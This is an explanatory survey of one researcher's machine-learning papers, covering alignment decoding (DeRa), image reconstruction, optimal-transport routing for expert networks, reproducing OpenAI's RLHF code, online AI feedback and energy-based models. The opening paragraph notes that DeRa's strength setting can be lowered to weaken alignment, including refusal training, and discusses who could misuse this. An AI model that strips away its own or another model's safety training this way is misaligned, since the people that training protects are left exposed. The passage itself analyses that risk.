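DeRa can weaken alignment as well as strengthen it, including the training that leads a model to refuse harmful requests. In their impact statement, Liu and colleagues present DeRa as part of a wider effort to make language models friendly, safe and harmless, and as a way to reduce training runs. They do not discuss misuse. Manujith and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that cheaper alignment lowers the barrier to deploying a model and may increase the risk of misuse.

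For open models, DeRa probably adds little to this risk, because anyone who has both models can already run the reference model alone, which is the same as setting λ to 0. If a company keeps its models' logits private, outsiders can't use the method on them. The risk would be more direct if a company let its users choose λ, and the company would then have to decide how low they could set it.

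## Other research, from image reconstruction to energy-based models

Liu's other papers range from removing rain from photographs to proving what language models can represent in theory. Liu was first author of the two earliest papers covered in detail here, but not of the other three, which are about training and understanding language models.

### Image reconstruction

Convolutional neural networks, which slide small learned filters across an image, are very good at repairing damaged images, but it is hard to tell why. One way to find out is to test whether a simpler model with some of the same components does as well. Liu, Chaman and colleagues (2020) did this with sparse coding in *Learning Multiscale Convolutional Dictionaries for Image Reconstruction*, which appeared in IEEE Transactions on Computational Imaging in 2022.

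In sparse coding, the computer describes an image as a sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a large dictionary. It looks for non-negative amounts of each atom that minimize

½ × squared difference between the image and the sum of atoms + penalty × total of the amounts.

The penalty keeps most amounts at zero. A standard algorithm starts with every amount at zero. At each step, it adjusts the amounts to reduce the remaining error, subtracts a small threshold from each and sets any negative amount to zero. If the atoms are sliding filters, the first step is the same calculation as one layer of a convolutional network.

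Earlier sparse coding models had done worse than neural networks on difficult images. Liu and colleagues suspected that this was partly because all the atoms in a dictionary were the same size, whereas a scan can contain streaks that run across the whole picture. The U-Net, a widely used network, handles several scales by shrinking the image in stages and enlarging it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. The researchers took the enlarging half, removed everything nonlinear and thinned out the filters, which left a dictionary with atoms of several sizes. Their model, MUSC, uses one such dictionary to encode the damaged image and another to build the clean one, and learns both from pairs of damaged and clean images.

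They measured quality as peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. On one set of photographs with artificial rain, MUSC scored 37.25 and the best neural network in the comparison scored 37.10. An earlier single-scale sparse coding model scored 34.07, which corresponds to roughly twice MUSC's squared error.

The medical tests were stricter because the organizers of both benchmarks keep the correct images secret. On chest CT scans, MUSC scored 36.08, the original U-Net 35.87 and a U-Net adapted to the dataset 36.00, but the adapted U-Net had only 0.6 million parameters, compared with 13.9 million for MUSC. On knee MRI scans without fat suppression, MUSC scored 35.5, close to the 35.9 of a U-Net that had more parameters, 214 million.

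Using several scales did not always help. MUSC was up to 0.5 decibels worse than single-scale sparse coding at sharpening blurred, low-resolution images. Blur mixes only neighbouring pixels, and the trained model hardly used its large atoms. Single-scale sparse coding was also better at removing random noise. These results support the researchers' explanation quite well, since the larger atoms helped when the damage was spread out but not when it was local. The researchers compared MUSC only with networks that also start from a preliminary image. Methods that build the scanner's physics into the network do somewhat better.

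Liu later worked on waves with the Basel group. WaveBench is a set of benchmark datasets for testing how well neural networks simulate wave propagation. Researchers can adapt SeisLM, a model trained on unlabelled seismic recordings, to tasks such as detecting earthquakes.

### Optimal transport and expert networks

An optimal transport problem has a set of sources with supplies, a set of targets with demands, and a cost for moving one unit between each pair. The solution is a plan, a table that gives the amount to send from each source (row) to each target (column). Each row must add up to its source's supply and each column to its target's demand, and the total cost must be as low as possible.

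Finding the exact plan is slow for large problems, so researchers usually add a regularization term that makes the calculation easier. With the most popular term, which is based on entropy, the plan sends at least a little from every source to every target. For 20 sources and 20 targets, all 400 entries in the plan are nonzero, while an exact plan needs at most 39 nonzero entries. A quadratic term leaves many entries at zero, but the user can't choose how many.

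In *Sparsity-Constrained Optimal Transport*, Liu and colleagues directly limited each column to at most k nonzero entries. Such a limit normally makes a problem much harder, because the computer has to work out which entries to keep. They avoided this by solving the dual problem, in which the unknowns are weights on the constraints instead of amounts. Even with the limit, the dual has no false peaks where a search could get stuck.

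Once the prices are known, each column follows from a short calculation. Each source's score is its price minus the cost of transport to that column's target. The computer keeps the k highest scores, subtracts the same number from each, and replaces any negative result with zero. It chooses that number so that the final amounts add up to the demand. Suppose four sources have scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 and the demand is 1. Without a limit, the sources send 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and nothing. With k = 2, the first two send 0.65 and 0.35, and with k = 1 the first source meets the whole demand.

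In general, the dual solves a slightly relaxed version of the original problem. The two have the same solution unless scores tie, in which case a column can have more than k nonzero entries. A larger k makes the dual smoother and quicker to solve but allows a denser plan.

The researchers developed the method for mixtures of experts, which are networks with many sub-networks called experts. Only a few experts process each piece of input, so the network can have many parameters without a matching increase in computation. A router assigns the pieces to experts. Liu and colleagues treated this assignment as optimal transport from image patches to experts, with a limit on how many patches each expert could receive. They trained image models on JFT-300M, a collection of about 305 million images, then tested them on ImageNet after giving them ten labelled examples per category. The table shows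 accuracy in per cent for two patch sizes, in pixels.

| Router | JFT, 32×32 | ImageNet, 32×32 | JFT, 16×16 | ImageNet, 16×16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 43.47 | 65.91 | 48.86 | 72.12 |
| Entropy-based transport | 44.26 | 65.87 | 49.80 | 72.26 |
| Sparsity-constrained transport | 44.30 | 66.52 | 50.29 | 72.76 |

The new router was best in every column, but by small margins. Most of its improvement over the top-k router on JFT came from using optimal transport at all, while nearly all of its improvement on ImageNet came from the new version.

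According to a footnote, Liu worked on the paper during an internship with Google's Brain team, so this was very probably the project from the summer of 2022 in Zurich. The paper used routing as one application of a general method. Liu returned to routing in *Routers in Vision Mixture of Experts* (2024), an empirical study of routers for image models.

### Rebuilding OpenAI's RLHF code

OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models on human preferences was public, but by 2023 it was hard to run. It needed an old version of the TensorFlow library and eight GPUs of a particular type, and some of the data was corrupted or lost. Liu was the second of three authors on *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a Hugging Face blog post about rebuilding OpenAI's code with newer tools. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) then presented the work in the blog track of ICLR 2024.

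They reproduced the training curves almost exactly for two tasks, in which GPT-2 had to continue a text in a positive tone or with vivid description. To do so, they had to copy many details that are easy to overlook:

- The model always writes 24 tokens, even if it produces an end marker earlier. A continuation without a full stop between tokens 16 and 24 gets a fixed reward of −1.
- The code divides the logits by the sampling temperature before it calculates probabilities. In an informal test without this step, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance deteriorated.
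- β changes during training. It starts at 0.15, and the code raises or lowers it to keep the KL divergence near a target of 6, so no single regularization strength describes the whole run.

The most surprising detail was in Adam, the algorithm that updates the model's weights. Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradient sizes plus a small constant, to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Users can set this constant in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the newer library, but in PyTorch its effective value starts much smaller and grows during training. The same setting therefore produces larger early updates in PyTorch.

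After two epochs of updates, the approximate KL divergence was 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.0004 with the original. With PyTorch's Adam, one token's probability had risen by a factor of 1.8, compared with at most 1.2 in the original run. When Huang and colleagues wrote a version of Adam that followed TensorFlow's formula, the differences nearly disappeared. The smaller GPT-2 model ended up performing about the same with either version, but GPT-2 XL was less stable with PyTorch's, and in one run its KL divergence reached 17.5.

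They did not reproduce OpenAI's summarization results. A training run took almost four days and would cost nearly $3,000 at the cloud price they quote, and the model overfitted even as its reward rose. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a follow-up that Liu did not co-write, filled much of this gap. It documents over 20 details of OpenAI's later summarization work, and its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

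### Feedback from a second model

DPO normally uses a fixed set of answer pairs, often written by other models. As training changes the model, its answers become less like those in the set, and it gets no feedback on its new answers. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead had the current model write two answers to a prompt at each training step. A second language model compares the two in both orders and picks the better one, and DPO or a similar method uses that choice to update the model.

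Liu was third of twelve authors, but the contribution statement credits Liu only with taking part in discussions.

The researchers trained the smallest version of PaLM 2 with a large version as the judge. They asked people to compare its answers with those of a model trained by DPO on fixed human preferences.

| Task | Online feedback won (%) | Tie (%) | Fixed data won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 63.74 | 28.57 | 7.69 |
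| Helpfulness | 58.60 | 21.20 | 20.20 |
| Harmlessness | 60.26 | 35.90 | 3.84 |

The model trained on fixed data began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, while the one trained with online feedback kept improving. The online model also wrote longer answers, which judges tend to prefer, but its summaries got higher ratings than those of the other models even at the same length.

Fresh answers may not have been the main reason for the gain, because the large judge was also new. With a judge as small as the model, the online version won only 35.8% of automatic comparisons with fixed-data DPO on summaries. A medium-sized judge raised this to 46.7%, and the large one to 82.1%. On helpfulness, though, a medium-sized model with the smallest judge won 59.4% of comparisons with fixed-data DPO, so fresh answers can help even when the judge is weak. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning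 Large Language Models* (2024) raises a related doubt about open models, whose gains from AI feedback may appear because the judge is more capable than the model that wrote the fine-tuning examples.

Developers can change the goal by rewriting the judge's instructions, which is a practical advantage. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer helpful and very short answers, the average length fell from about 120 tokens to 40. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 to 3.26 out of 5, barely above the model's 3.19 before alignment.

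Later researchers gave the model more information than a choice between two answers. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, had the judge give each answer a reward and used the rewards to weight the answers in supervised fine-tuning. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 commented on them. Haiku also served as the reward model, and giving it these comments reduced the need for judgments from Opus, the more expensive model.

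### Energy-based models

Most language models score one token at a time. An energy-based model gives a single score R(y) to each complete answer y, and the answer's probability is

exp(R(y)) / (the sum of exp(R) over all possible answers).

The name "energy-based" comes from physics, where states with lower energy are more likely. Here the energy is the score with its sign reversed. The sum, called the partition function, has far too many terms to compute, like the sum in DeRa's exact mixture. This makes energy-based models hard to train and to sample from.

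Energy-based models matter for alignment because the theoretical optimum that DeRa uses is one. Its score for a response y is r(y)/β + log ref(y), which is the reward divided by the regularization strength, plus the log-probability under the reference model. Alignment training moves a next-token model towards this optimum, so the model learns to approximate an energy-based one.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, asked how closely it can do so. Liu was fourth of five authors. They proved that every energy-based model over answers of limited length has an exact next-token equivalent, and the reverse. To convert the first kind into the second, each token's logit must be

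the token's own score + V(the text including that token),

where V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the logits at the next position. V measures how good the possible continuations are. It depends on later logits, so the calculation has to run backwards from the end of the answer.

For example, starting with token C might lead to two answers that each score 1, while starting with D leads to one that scores 2 and one that scores 0. The average score is the same, but V is log(e + e), or about 1.69, after C and log(e² + 1), or about 2.13, after D. If the first tokens have no score of their own, the next-token model should choose D with a probability of 0.61, the same probability that the energy-based model gives to the two answers starting with D combined.

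DeRa's approximation error comes from leaving out this term. In the earlier example with tokens A and B, the normalizing sum after B was 0.6 at λ = 0.5. Adding log 0.6 to B's logit gives A its correct probability of 0.625.

The conversion is impractical because the computation it requires grows exponentially with the length of the answer. The opposite conversion takes little computation. But Blondel and colleagues also proved that the two kinds of model have the same lowest possible loss when trained on example answers. A next-token model that reached this minimum would have learned V without anyone computing it. They tested this on artificial languages small enough for a computer to calculate the partition function exactly. Both models reached the same loss, and their training curves were very close throughout.

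The proof bears on a dispute about whether next-token prediction is too short-sighted for planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that the training objective itself causes models to fail at planning. The proof suggests instead that the objective is sound and that the difficulty is in reaching its minimum. However, it shows only what is possible, because it assumes a model that can represent any function. A real model has to estimate the value of all possible futures from the text so far, which may be much harder than scoring a finished answer.

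The paper's error bound is also weak for long answers. The KL divergence is at most 2 × the maximum length × the largest error in any logit. For 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, it could reach 2, which would make answers about seven times too likely on geometric average.

The basic connection was not new. The formula for V is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, a standard result in reinforcement learning, though Blondel and colleagues derived it more simply from the ordinary rules of probability. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better If You Treat It as an Energy-Based One* (2022) had already introduced a training method based on the connection and reported more coherent output.

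Liu and Blondel also worked on two related papers from January 2025. In one, Roulet and colleagues derived training losses from f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence. In the other, Sander and colleagues trained an energy-based model together with an estimate of its partition function. This avoids slow sampling during training, but the model still needs it to generate answers.

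The energy-based paper, an ICML 2026 poster, is Liu's latest known research. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, a broader account from November 2026, similarly describes next-token models as samplers that use learned probabilities in place of exact ones that nobody can compute. Blondel and colleagues leave open how much this approximation is helped by the reasoning that newer models write before they answer.
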